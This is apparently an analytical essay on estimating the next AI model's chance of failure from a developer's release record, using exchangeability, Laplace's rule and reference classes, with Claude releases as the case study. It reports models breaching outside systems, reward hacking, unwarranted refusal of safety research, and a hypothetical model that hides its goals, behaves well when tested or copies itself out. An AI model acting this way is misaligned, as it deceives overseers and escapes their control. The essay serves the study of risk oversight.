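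An assessor with 12 past generations and one future one has n = 13. If the 13 belong to an exchangeable sequence of 100, the error in any probability is at most 26 percentage points. This bound falls to 5 points for a sequence of 520 and to 1 point for a sequence of 2,600. No developer will release 520 models, so a sequence that long has to be hypothetical. Kerns and Székely complain that such bounds give little insight for samples of moderate size. But the bounds are worst cases, and an assessor who would extend the exchangeable sequence indefinitely has no such error.

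#### Negative weights

Kerns and Székely instead keep de Finetti's formula exact for every finite exchangeable sequence by letting some of the weights in μ be negative. For the pair with one flawed component, the weights can be −1/2 on p = 0, −1/2 on p = 1, and 2 on p = 1/2, which add up to 1. The probability of 11 is then −1/2 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 0, and that of 10 is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The weights aren't unique. Janson and colleagues reproduce the same pair with −5/8 on each of 0 and 1, and 9/8 on each of 1/3 and 2/3.

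The result is useful for proving theorems, but an assessor can't be −50% confident that a developer's models never fail. If an assessor's beliefs about a record require negative weights, they don't describe models that share an unknown failure probability, and methods that start from an ordinary prior over p don't apply.

#### Predicting without the infinite sequence

An assessor can also do without the infinite sequence entirely. Zabell describes a rule, which de Finetti published in 1937, that needs only the past trials and the next one to be exchangeable. For a clean record it is easy to derive. Let a be the chance, judged before seeing any results, that none of the 13 generations will fail, and b the chance that exactly one will. There are 13 equally probable places for a single failure, so the chance of 12 clean generations followed by a failure is b/13. The chance of 13 clean ones is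 a. Once the first 12 have turned out clean, these are the only possibilities left, and the chance that the thirteenth fails is

b / (b + 13a)

If a and b are equal, this is 1/14, the same as Laplace's figure. If the assessor thought beforehand that no failures was three times as probable as exactly one, it is 1/40, or 2.5%. If they thought exactly one failure was three times as probable as none, it is 3/16, or 19%. So assessors who agree that the 13 generations are exchangeable can still disagree widely about the next one, depending on how probable they thought a clean run was relative to exactly one failure.

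Exchangeability even allows a clean record to raise the estimated chance that the next model fails. An assessor who was certain that exactly one of the 13 would fail has a = 0, and after 12 clean generations must conclude that the thirteenth will fail. This can't happen if the sequence could continue indefinitely, because with a shared unknown p a clean release always lowers the estimate or leaves it unchanged. People who find a clean record reassuring are therefore relying on more than the exchangeability of the models being assessed.

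### The next model has to belong too

Because an assessor can examine only past models, it is easy to check whether those are similar to each other and overlook whether the next one is similar to them. Suppose someone draws 12 balls from one urn and a thirteenth from another. The first 12 draws are exchangeable with each other and are good evidence about the first urn, but they are evidence about the second only if there is some reason to think the two urns are alike. Likewise, a developer could show that its 12 past models were very similar without showing that the next one is like them.

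The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that the next model belongs with the earlier ones, and puts its chance of failing at 7% if it does and 50% if it doesn't. The overall chance of failure is then 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 20%. Three-quarters of this comes from the possibility that the record doesn't apply, and a longer clean record would do almost nothing to reduce that part.

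#### A test with the labels removed

One test for exchangeability is whether learning the models' names and dates would change an assessor's bets on which one failed. The test can be pictured with 13 sealed envelopes, 12 for the past models and one for the next, each containing a slip that reads "failed" or "clean". The assessor sets aside the actual outcomes, because exchangeability concerns what they would have believed before seeing them. A seller reveals that exactly one slip reads "failed" and offers a ticket on each envelope that pays $130 if the slip is inside. Without labels, every ticket is worth $10. The seller then writes the models' names and dates on the envelopes. If the assessor would now pay to swap a ticket on the oldest model for one on the newest, the models are not exchangeable.

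Equal bets on single models are necessary for exchangeability but not enough. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of failing. The first two come from the same base model and always fail together, while the third is independent of them. A bet on any one model failing is worth the same as a bet on any other, but the probability that only the first two fail (110) is 9%, and the probability that only the first and third fail (101) is zero. The assessor should therefore also check that bets on different pairs failing are worth the same, and likewise for larger groups of equal size.

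If the assessor intends to count the marks in the record, the bets should also be about those marks. Recent models have had less time for their failures to surface, so their marks aren't exchangeable with those of older models, even if the models themselves are.

The result of the envelope test depends on what the assessor knows. Poirier quotes a Bayesian textbook in which Andrew Gelman and colleagues write that ignorance implies exchangeability, and that the less we know about a problem, the more confidently we can claim exchangeability. Someone who has heard only that a company released 13 models would pass the test, but someone who knows that the newest model can break into servers and the oldest couldn't would probably fail it. I don't see how the first person's ignorance could be a reason for the second to pool the models, so the test is only meaningful if the assessor uses everything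 they know.

A record of 12 releases without a failure can be arranged in only one way, so it gives no evidence about whether order matters. Anthropic's record has three failures in 29 releases, all after the first 12. If the releases were exchangeable, all 3,654 ways of placing three failures would be equally probable, and 680 of them, or 19%, would leave the first 12 free of failures. The late failures are therefore only weak evidence against exchangeability, and the assessor has to rely mainly on what they know about how the models differ.

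### Exchangeable only within groups

An assessor who fails the envelope test needn't discard the whole record. Suppose that 8 of the 12 past releases were minor updates and 4 were big jumps in capability. The assessor might accept any shuffle among the updates and any shuffle among the jumps, but object to swapping an update with a jump. The trials are then partially exchangeable, meaning exchangeable only within groups. The probability of a sequence depends on the number of failures among the updates and the number among the jumps. Specifying these probabilities takes 44 numbers, compared with 12 under full exchangeability and 4,095 with no exchangeability assumption.

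If both groups could continue indefinitely, each has its own unknown failure probability, and the assessor needs a joint prior over the two. That prior determines how much the record of updates should affect the estimate for jumps. If the assessor is sure that the two probabilities are equal, all 12 releases count, and a uniform prior gives a 1/14 chance (7%) that the next big jump fails. If the assessor thinks the two probabilities are independent, only the 4 jumps count, and the chance is 1/6 (17%). Most people would want a prior between these two extremes.

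The members of a narrower group are easier to defend as alike, but the group contains fewer trials. If each model has its own group, there is no record to learn from. The assessor should define the groups and decide what counts as a generation before looking at the outcomes.

Poirier uses "partial exchangeability" in another sense, in which the chance of each outcome may depend on the one before it, and sequences are equally probable if they start with the same outcome and contain the same number of each kind of transition, such as clean to failed. The sequences 0010 and 0100 would be equally probable, while 0001 could differ because no release follows its failure. This assumption might suit a developer that tightens its safeguards after every failure. But a record of 12 with few failures contains very few transitions out of a failure, and a clean record contains none.

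### A judgement or a fact about the process

De Finetti, famous for the aphorism "Probability does not exist," thought that probabilities describe a person's beliefs and not the world. On this view, the claim that generations are exchangeable is a judgement, and the unknown p is a convenient fiction that helps people organise their beliefs about things they can observe. Poirier, who shares the view, writes that such restrictions on belief are neither true nor false.

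This has some advantages for records of AI models. The assessor doesn't have to explain what it would mean for a model that exists only once to have a true failure probability. It also answers an old objection to the rule of succession, that nature is not an urn. Zabell credits the English logician W. E. Johnson with seeing, in 1924, that one needn't claim it is, because observations resemble draws from an urn to the extent that one judges them exchangeable. Assessors who agree on exchangeability must also use the same formula, and can disagree only about the prior.

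However, a judgement can be consistent and still lead to bad forecasts. Zabell calls de Finetti's account of induction one of coherence, meaning that if you judge past and future to be exchangeable, you must expect future frequencies to resemble past ones. The account gives no reason to make that judgement, and Poirier concedes that there is no guarantee of good predictions. A developer's safety team might sincerely consider its next model exchangeable with the last twelve, and on the strict subjective reading no fact could show them to be wrong.

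The alternative is to treat exchangeability as a claim about the process that produces the models, for example that the developer's training and testing give each generation the same chance of failing. Evidence about data, methods and capabilities can count for or against this claim. A regulator would naturally want a claim of this kind. But taken literally, it is almost certainly false, because developers change their models on purpose, so the assessor has to argue that it is close enough to the truth.

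I suspect that defending an estimate takes much the same argument under either reading. A regulator who hears "I judge these models exchangeable" will ask why, and the reasons will be facts about the process. The readings do differ over which calculations make sense. Someone who regards p as a fiction can still estimate the chance that the next model fails, since that needs only a prior and the record. But a confidence bound is a bound on the true value of p, so anyone who quotes one must believe that this value exists, which is a claim about the process.

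## Deciding whether the next model belongs with the earlier ones

An assessor who estimates the next model's chance of failing from past models has to decide which past models it resembles, and several answers are defensible. Suppose Anthropic's next release is a new Opus, one of its larger models. The assessor could group it with all earlier Claude models, only earlier Opus models, or only models released since Anthropic tightened its test security. The table uses the 29 named releases and three known breaches counted earlier.

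| Class that the new Opus model would join | Releases | Known breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude releases since Claude 3 Opus | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Claude releases since January 2026 | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Opus models | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Opus models since January 2026 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Claude releases since the July 2026 disclosure | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Every row describes the new model correctly, and the shares run from 0% to 40%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn's question about which features of the first shark had to recur was an early version of it. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His advice works for a life insurer, who can narrow "40-year-olds" to "40-year-old smokers" and still have thousands of deaths to count. An assessor of AI models runs out of cases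 after very little narrowing. Among the five Opus models since January 2026, one newly discovered breach would raise the share from 40% to 60%.

Treating probability as a personal belief doesn't remove the problem, because the assessor still has to decide how much each class should influence that belief. Choosing a class by what causes failures is better than choosing the narrowest one. If breaches come mainly from hacking ability combined with an open internet connection, the right class is models that had both, and the brand name matters only to the extent that it helps predict which models those are. But this requires a theory of why models fail. There is some evidence about breaches on which to build one, but there are no cases of catastrophe.

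### Anthropic's continuity argument

Anthropic's risk reports contain the best-documented argument by a developer that a new model belongs with the old ones. They cover a narrower failure than a breach. In its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic examines whether the model has "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that could lead it to attempt potentially catastrophic sabotage across a wide range of ordinary use. Such a model might, for example, check in every high-stakes interaction whether it had a chance to disable its monitoring.

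Customers and staff used Opus 4.5 and earlier models widely, sometimes for high-stakes work. Anthropic argues that if any of these models had consistently pursued misaligned goals, somebody would probably have seen warning signs. Nobody did, so Anthropic infers that its way of building models tends to produce models without such goals. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability, so it very probably lacks them too. Anthropic thinks a dramatic change between the two is unlikely and that it would probably have caught a small one.

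This judgment depends mostly on how the new model compares with its immediate predecessor and on how closely people watched that predecessor. The number of clean models does not affect it. Suppose an assessor begins with a 10% chance that the predecessor had dangerous goals. If people were watching closely enough to have a 90% chance of seeing signs of them, seeing none lowers the 10% to about 1%. If they had only a 50% chance, seeing none lowers it to about 5%. One model that many people studied closely can therefore be better evidence than several that nobody examined.

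Anthropic offers some evidence that people were looking, estimating that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are searching its deployed models for serious misalignment at any given time. It also reports that the problems it saw after release had generally appeared in earlier testing, such as Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that passed particular tests without solving the underlying problem. The closest thing to an exception was that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with certain safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic hadn't noticed this, but learned of it before the launch.

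#### Where the argument stops

Anthropic writes that inferring a new model's safety from its predecessor's is "not a fully general form of argument" and can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument requires a predecessor with similar training, deployment experience, and abilities not dramatically below the new model's. People must also have looked hard for warning signs in that predecessor and found nothing significant.

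The report lists circumstances that would put its conclusions in doubt. Anthropic's assumption of gradual progress fails if a new model goes through at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes (practice attempts that training rewards or penalises) as the previous model in serious use. It also fails if changes in pretraining bring gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power. The conclusions would also be in doubt if the new model's reasoning improved by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, or if it scored above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests a model's capacity for subtle malign action.

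Numerical limits set in advance are better than a general claim of similarity because they restrain a developer tempted to call any new model similar. However, the fivefold limits compare each model only with the one before it, so three successive fourfold increases would multiply the amount of training by 64 without reaching the limit. The last model could differ greatly from the first, and an assessor who had pooled them all would see no sign of this in the individual comparisons.

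Anthropic's own account of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, raises another difficulty. Anthropic writes that alignment is very sensitive to the details of this stage, so its conclusions don't automatically extend to similar later models. It therefore wants a new alignment audit for nearly every new model, exempting only small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute. If small changes in fine-tuning can alter a model's alignment, then similar scale is weak evidence of similar alignment. Anthropic can reply that it also relies on the audit of Opus 4.6 itself and on the claim that the model couldn't have hidden dangerous goals from that audit. It considers none of these three supports, including continuity, sufficient alone.

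Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also show how a close resemblance can mislead. Anthropic judged the two to be moderately different, yet Opus 4.5 has no known breach, while an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. This doesn't refute the argument, because a breach during a hacking exercise need not come from a coherent hidden goal, but it weakens the premise that people would have noticed trouble. Anthropic expected affected users to report a significant share of highly consequential incidents, even in settings it didn't monitor. When it contacted two of the breached organisations in July, neither had detected anything.

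#### The Mythos Preview jump

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), Anthropic applied the continuity argument to Mythos Preview, whose abilities exceeded those of Opus 4.6 by more than the gap between earlier releases. Anthropic therefore gave the argument less weight, but still gave it some because it thought the parts of development that matter most for alignment had changed less than the abilities had.

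It also discounted evidence from Anthropic's researchers, who had deliberately trained misaligned models and found it hard to produce subtle ones. In one exercise they used heavy-handed training to instil a misaligned objective, then needed further intensive training to stop the model readily confessing it. This suggested that a small accident in ordinary training wouldn't create a skilled deceiver. But the experiments used models no more capable than Sonnet 4, and Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's much greater ability significantly limited its confidence that the result would carry over. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

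Reducing the weight was the right response, although Anthropic gave no figure for the reduction. The breaches haven't coincided with the jumps in ability. Mythos Preview has no known breach, while Opus 4.6, which Anthropic considered close to its predecessor, has one. With only three failures, this pattern could easily be due to luck or a difference in testing.

#### The August report and the change of rating

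Claim 3.1 of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" unlikely in Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Misalignment is pervasive if it shows up over a broad range of inputs, and severe if it could contribute to one of the catastrophic pathways that Anthropic lists.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the inference. Earlier models were less capable but had similar training, Anthropic would have detected severe pervasive misalignment in them, and it found none. The claim that Anthropic would have detected it assumes that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. If a model had that ability, a lack of warning signs would be almost no evidence against misalignment.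 The report lists among its limitations that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

Anthropic's overall rating barely changed until August 2026. In a pilot report on Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which contains the same appendix on Opus 4.6's continuity with past models, rated it "very low but not negligible". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". In August the rating became "low". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1,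 Anthropic also cited increased uncertainty after the disclosures.

The incidents seem to have lowered Anthropic's trust in its overall reasoning more than they changed the continuity claim. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's individual claims still implied a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" out of caution. He agrees with that choice and says he would have made it even if he accepted every claim. This is sensible when an argument has just turned out to have a gap, since the error may lie in a premise that nobody has identified yet.

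thezvi doubts, however, that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model, since it found the breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure. This objection is only partly on target. Missing six bad runs among some 141,000 is compatible with noticing a misalignment that appears in a large share of them. The objection has more force against misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. As thezvi notes, the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. Anthropic has less confidence about this kind of misalignment than about the pervasive kind.

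The August report also raises the reference class problem in a new form. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI's Hugging Face incident made Anthropic less confident that pervasive misalignment arises only when researchers deliberately train for it. If so, Anthropic was treating another company's models as evidence about its own. That seems right, but a developer that learns from other companies' failures should also count those companies' models when it draws reassurance from the record of past models.

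Even the size of a jump depends on what one measures. Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. thezvi reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general capability index, and estimates this at about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. An assessor worried about sabotage of research might reasonably decide from the second gap that Model 2 does not belong with its predecessors.

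#### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed several of these reports, and the terms of its reviews show how hard it is for an outsider to verify a claim of continuity. For its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR could draw on its own measurements of Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and on nonpublic evidence from Anthropic. Running the same test on four successive models is a good way to judge whether they change gradually, but this test covers software tasks, not the models' goals.

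The October review of the August report had a narrower basis. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR reports that the company made no redactions and that no conclusion changed. Reviewers in this position can test whether claim 3.1 follows from its premises, but they can't independently establish that the earlier models showed no warning signs, because that would require searching transcripts and monitoring logs.

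In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns AI systems speeding up research, METR states that both Anthropic's report and its own review cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applies to Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Including weaker models but not stronger ones makes sense for risks that depend on ability. If a model lacks the skill to do some harm, a weaker one probably lacks it too, but a stronger one may have it.

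### Testing the order of the failures

Anyone with the list of releases can check one consequence of exchangeability without access to a developer's files. If the generations are exchangeable, the failures are equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. Suppose a record has three failures in 15 generations, all among the last five. There are 455 ways to place three failures among 15 generations, and 10 of them put all three in the last five, so the chance is 10/455, or about 2%. In general, the chance that all s failures fall among the last k of n generations is

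C(k, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n.

A result of 2% is a good reason to doubt that the last five belong with the first ten. It doesn't identify the cause, which might be worse models, harder tests or a more thorough search for failures. The assessor has to choose the check before looking at the record, since almost any record contains some odd pattern. One natural choice is the position of the first failure, and in the example the chance that it comes at the eleventh generation or later is also 2%.

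In the Claude record, the three failures are the 14th, 17th and 20th of 29 releases. The table lists several checks and, for each one, the chance of a result at least as extreme if the releases that check covers were exchangeable.

| Releases included | Pattern | Arrangements | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | First failure at the 14th or later | 560 of 3,654 | 15% |
| All 29 | Three failures within seven consecutive releases | 365 of 3,654 | 10% |
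| All 29 | Every failure among the 16 Opus, Fable and Mythos releases | 560 of 3,654 | 15% |
| The 17 released by the end of April 2026 | First failure at the 14th or later | 6 of 136 | 4% |
| The 11 of those from Sonnet 3.7 onwards | First failure at the 8th or later | 6 of 55 | 11% |

The full record gives no strong reason to reject exchangeability. But if the assessor leaves out the 12 releases since the end of April 2026 as too recent to judge, two failures remain, both among the last four of 17 releases. Under exchangeability, the chance of both falling that late is 4%. This suggests that the later models are worse, but Anthropic's cybersecurity tests changed over the same period, and both failures occurred in such tests. Starting the record at Sonnet 3.7, to make the tests more comparable, raises the chance to 11%.

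Changes in testing may therefore account for part of the apparent trend, though they don't rule out a real one. Hacking ability also grew over the same months, and an assessor can't separate its effect from that of more testing by looking at the order of the failures. The 4% result should also be read alongside the other checks, because with five checks on overlapping data, a result that would occur by chance one time in 23 is not very surprising.

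#### A record with no failures

An assessor with 12 clean generations can't run the test, because every ordering of a clean record is the same. The record would look identical even if the models had become steadily more dangerous without yet failing.

If 12 generations are exchangeable, a single failure has a 1/12 chance (about 8%) of falling in the last one. That is the most suspicious place for it, so a single failure can never be surprising at the usual one-in-twenty level. Two failures pass that level only if both are among the last three generations, which happens in 3 of 66 arrangements (4.5%).

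The test also has little power to detect real differences between generations. Suppose the chance of failure is 10% in each of the first six generations and 30% in each of the last six. A test based on the position of the first failure, at the 5% significance level, would detect this rise only about 13% of the time. A non-significant result from twelve generations is therefore almost no evidence that they are alike, and a developer shouldn't present it as such.

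A more informative check is to run the old and new models in the same test environments. The developer can collect hundreds of runs for each and notice differences that a single verdict of "failed" or "clean" would hide. Anthropic did something like this when it replayed the July incident with the outside software project, and Mythos 5 began the attack far more often than three other models did. Its report on Opus 4.6 is more reassuring. Although Anthropic had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, it found reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) at about the same rate as in earlier models, except for a moderate increase in over-eager behaviour on tasks that used a computer's graphical interface.

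This kind of comparison works even if no model has ever failed in deployment. But it relies on the models behaving in tests roughly as they would elsewhere, so a model that recognised the tests and behaved well in them could pass every comparison with its predecessors. Software and vehicle safety engineers use formal methods for systems that have changed since their last trial, and these methods also start from an argument about how the new version relates to the old one.

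### Whether the first dangerous model would resemble the others

Every check so far needs an earlier model that could have failed. There may be no earlier model that could have caused a catastrophe, and people disagree about whether a record of less capable models is then any evidence about the next one.

On one view, the first model able to cause a catastrophe differs in kind from all earlier models. Those models caused no catastrophe because they couldn't, so their clean record reflects their weakness and not their goals. The reference class of models able to cause a catastrophe has no members yet, and it is a mistake to estimate its rate of catastrophe from models that lacked the ability. Dario Amodei's claim that today's AI is misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe but lacks the capability is a version of this view.

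The worry is greater if a model can plan to avoid detection. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in principle decide it can't risk getting caught and do nothing suspicious for many months after release. Such a model would look like a well-behaved one until it had a good opportunity to misbehave. Watching its predecessors, or the model itself, would give no warning, and we would expect a longer clean record whether or not the danger was real.

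The opposing view is that change is gradual. Anthropic thinks that models at or below the current frontier are very unlikely to reach a strategy of perfect concealment without intermediate failures. A model has to become a competent schemer before it can become a flawless one, and Opus 4.5 was poor at being subtle when testers tried to elicit scheming from it. Similarly, Anthropic would expect a model that tried to copy itself to outside servers to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. On this view, dangerous goals would lead to clumsy attempts by weaker models, so the absence of such attempts is informative.

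An example shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a developer's methods would lead to a catastrophe once its models became able to cause one. Assume that safe methods never produce a warning. Assume also that unsafe methods would have a 90% chance of producing a visible warning within 12 generations if change is gradual, and no chance if the first dangerous model differs in kind. After 12 generations without a warning, an assessor who is certain that change is gradual should lower the 20% to about 2%, while one who is certain that the first dangerous model will differ in kind should leave it at 20%. An assessor who thinks the two views equally likely should lower it to about 12%, and no warning-free record, however long, could lower it below 11%.

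A gradualist can't treat the real record as clean. The breaches of 2026 look like the intermediate failures that gradualists expect, and Anthropic eventually found misalignment in them. They differ from hidden long-term goals, so they don't prove that a catastrophe is coming. But anyone who argues that warnings would precede a disaster should count these breaches as possible warnings and be troubled that they went unnoticed for months.

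#### Repair

The gradualist's best reply is that developers fix the problems they find, so the failure rate may fall even as abilities rise. Some evidence supports this. In its Mythos Preview update, Anthropic said the model appeared to be its best aligned to date, reported better monitoring than it had for Opus 4.6, and saw an achievable path to significant improvement on the problems it had identified. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 later took severely harmful actions in a simulated exercise much less often than Mythos 5. If this continues, counting the earlier models' failures would make the next model look worse than it is.

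However, developers can repair only the problems they detect. Anthropic checks its training environments for flaws in advance, but it admits that the check missed some before Mythos Preview trained on them. Repairs can also make the remaining problems harder to see. thezvi worries that a developer who knows what it will measure will tend to manage the measurement, even without training on it directly. Repairs also have to keep up with models' abilities. In the same update, Anthropic wrote that the errors it had found in its processes reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models, and that it needed to speed up work on mitigations to keep risks low.

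Even if breaches are becoming less frequent, the risk of a catastrophe may not be falling. A developer might eliminate careless breaches by isolating its test environments and blocking suspicious actions, while doing little about what a model would attempt with greater power. An assessor could then justifiably lower the estimated probability of a breach without lowering that of a catastrophe.

#### Which ability comes first

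Much of the dispute is about whether models learn to conceal their intentions before or after they become able to do catastrophic harm. If the ability to do harm comes first, a badly misaligned model will probably make detectable mistakes, and developers will have a chance to respond. If concealment comes first, these warnings may stop when developers most need them. The order could differ between kinds of harm, since breaking into a poorly defended system takes less planning than a long campaign of sabotage.

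One measure of concealment is how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, because people and automated monitors can read written reasoning. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, without written reasoning, solved about half of the mathematics problems that take a person around 3.3 minutes. That is little time to plan sabotage, and the lack of change between the two models supports the continuity argument from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. This evidence doesn't extend to later models with greater abilities.

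For current models, this evidence probably favours the gradualists. thezvi, who is sceptical of much of the August report, still thinks models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but expects this to become less true over time. In a post on alignment assessments, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that today's assessments aren't critical because models at the Mythos level seem unlikely, on priors, to cause a catastrophe. Both judgements depend on how capable the models are. An assessor who relies on them should therefore measure each new model's ability to conceal, and give the earlier models less weight as soon as that ability improves noticeably, even if none of them has failed.

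## Estimating the chance that the next model fails: Laplace's rule

An assessor first decides which past models to group with the next one, then counts the generations in that group, n, and the number that failed, s. Laplace's rule estimates the probability that the next model fails as (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that every value of the failure probability p was equally likely before the record began. When n is only 12, this assumption has a considerable effect on the estimate.

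### Deriving the rule

Suppose the generations share one unknown p, as de Finetti's theorem allows. For a given p, a record with s failures and n − s clean generations has probability pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Under a uniform prior, all values of p start with the same weight, so after the record the weight on each value is proportional to that expression. The chance that the next generation fails is the average of p under these weights:

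∫₀¹ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp

For whole numbers j and k, the integral of pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ from 0 to 1 equals j! k!/(j + k + 1)!. The top integral is therefore (s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)! and the bottom one is s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!. Their ratio simplifies to (s + 1)/(n + 2). With 12 clean generations, the top integral is 1/182 and the bottom one is 1/13, so the estimate is 13/182 = 1/14, or 7.1%.

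We can get 1/14 without calculus. We drop a point at random on a line from 0 to 1 and call its position p. Then we drop another random point for each generation and count the generation as failed if its point lands to the left of p, which happens with probability p. If twelve generations are clean, p is the leftmost of 13 points, so the next generation fails only if its point lands to the left of all 13. Each of the 14 points is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance is 1/14.

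### How much of the answer comes from the prior

The uniform prior belongs to a larger family, the Beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) prior gives each value of p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and the same calculation yields

(s + a)/(n + a + b)

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior in effect adds *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary clean generations to the real record. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which adds one of each.

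The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), adds half a failure and half a success. Harold Jeffreys wanted to derive priors from the form of the data instead of from anyone's opinions. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) note in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* that people usually defend his principle because it doesn't depend on how one expresses the unknown quantity. The uniform prior does depend on this, because if all values of p are equally likely, the values of p², the chance that two given generations both fail, are not all equally likely.

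An assessor with an opinion about the failure rate can choose a and b to match it. Someone who expected one release in ten to fail, but was not very confident in that estimate, might use Beta(1, 9).

| Prior | Chance of failure before any record | After 12 clean | After 12 clean and then 1 failure | At least one failure in the 12 after 12 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1/14 = 7.1% | 2/15 = 13.3% | 48% |
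| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 0.5/13 = 3.8% | 1.5/14 = 10.7% | 29% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 1/22 = 4.5% | 2/23 = 8.7% | 36% |

The highest estimate after 12 clean generations is almost twice the lowest, although all three assessors saw the same record. A longer clean record wouldn't close the relative gap between the uniform and Jeffreys priors. After 1,200 clean generations, they would give 0.083% and 0.042%, still a factor of two apart, because with no failures the estimate is roughly a/n, and a comes from the assessor's prior. Observed failures do narrow the gap. With three failures in 29 releases, as in the Claude record, the three priors give 12.9%, 11.7% and 10.3%.

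#### Is an even chance of failure a sensible starting point?

The uniform and Jeffreys priors both start from a 50% chance that a developer's first model fails. Tom Davidson objects to this starting point in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task. Laplace's rule, applied yearly from the start of AI research in 1956, implies a 91% chance that researchers would have succeeded within the first ten years. Davidson thinks this ignores the common knowledge that ambitious projects rarely succeed at once. For model releases, the uniform prior implies a 92% chance of at least one failure in the first twelve. Few people in 2023, when models could barely use a computer, would have put the chance of a breach that high.

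*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an online essay, makes a related objection. A uniform prior considers a probability between 0 and 0.0001 just as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. But many processes produce an outcome only in rare edge cases, so very small probabilities should get extra weight.

Zabell thinks the uniform prior can't be defended as an expression of ignorance. Jevons claimed that a proposition containing a made-up word has an even chance of being true. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether, by the same reasoning, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for people who know no Arabic. Anyone who understands the words "the next model will break into a company's servers" already knows something about how likely that is. The uniform prior is better regarded as a cautious choice, because it gives a higher estimate than the other two priors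 in the table. That may suit a regulator, but a regulator who uses it for that reason should say so.

Davidson replaces the 50% chance that the first trial produces the event with a first-trial probability of 1/N. If the prior contains v imaginary occurrences of the event, the estimate after n trials without it is 1/(N + n/v). For Beta(1, 9), N is 10 and v is 1, which gives the 1/22 in the table. For the Jeffreys prior, N is 2 and v is ½, which gives 1/26, the same as 0.5/13.

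The formula also shows that a short clean record barely lowers an estimate that was already low. Davidson suggests choosing the first-trial probability by comparison with similar undertakings, and in a made-up example a one-in-four chance of success within 20 trials gives a first-trial probability of 1/61. An assessor who started there would have an estimate of 1.6% before the record and 1/73, or 1.4%, after 12 clean generations. Somebody who quotes a very low failure probability after a dozen clean releases must therefore have started with a very low one.

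#### Averaging over priors

An assessor who can't choose between priors can give each one some weight and update the weights using the record. The probability of 12 clean generations is 1/13, or 7.7%, under the uniform prior, 16% under the Jeffreys prior and 43% under Beta(1, 9). If the three priors start with equal weight, their weights become about 12%, 24% and 64%, in proportion to these probabilities. The weighted average of their estimates of the chance that the next model fails is then 4.7%.

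This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the estimate still depends on the prior. A fourth prior with a first-trial failure probability of one in a thousand would do even better, because a clean record always favours the prior that makes failure least likely.

### Forecasting several generations ahead

To forecast several generations, an assessor multiplies the chances that each is clean, updating the estimate as each result comes in. With a uniform prior and 12 clean generations, the chance that the next 12 are also clean is

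13/14 × 14/15 × 15/16 × … × 24/25 = 13/25

which leaves a 48% chance of at least one failure. In general, the chance that the next m generations are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). An assessor who kept the estimate fixed at 1/14 would get 59%, which is too high. Forecasts made this way leave out the possibility that p is well below 1/14, in which case a long clean run would be unremarkable.

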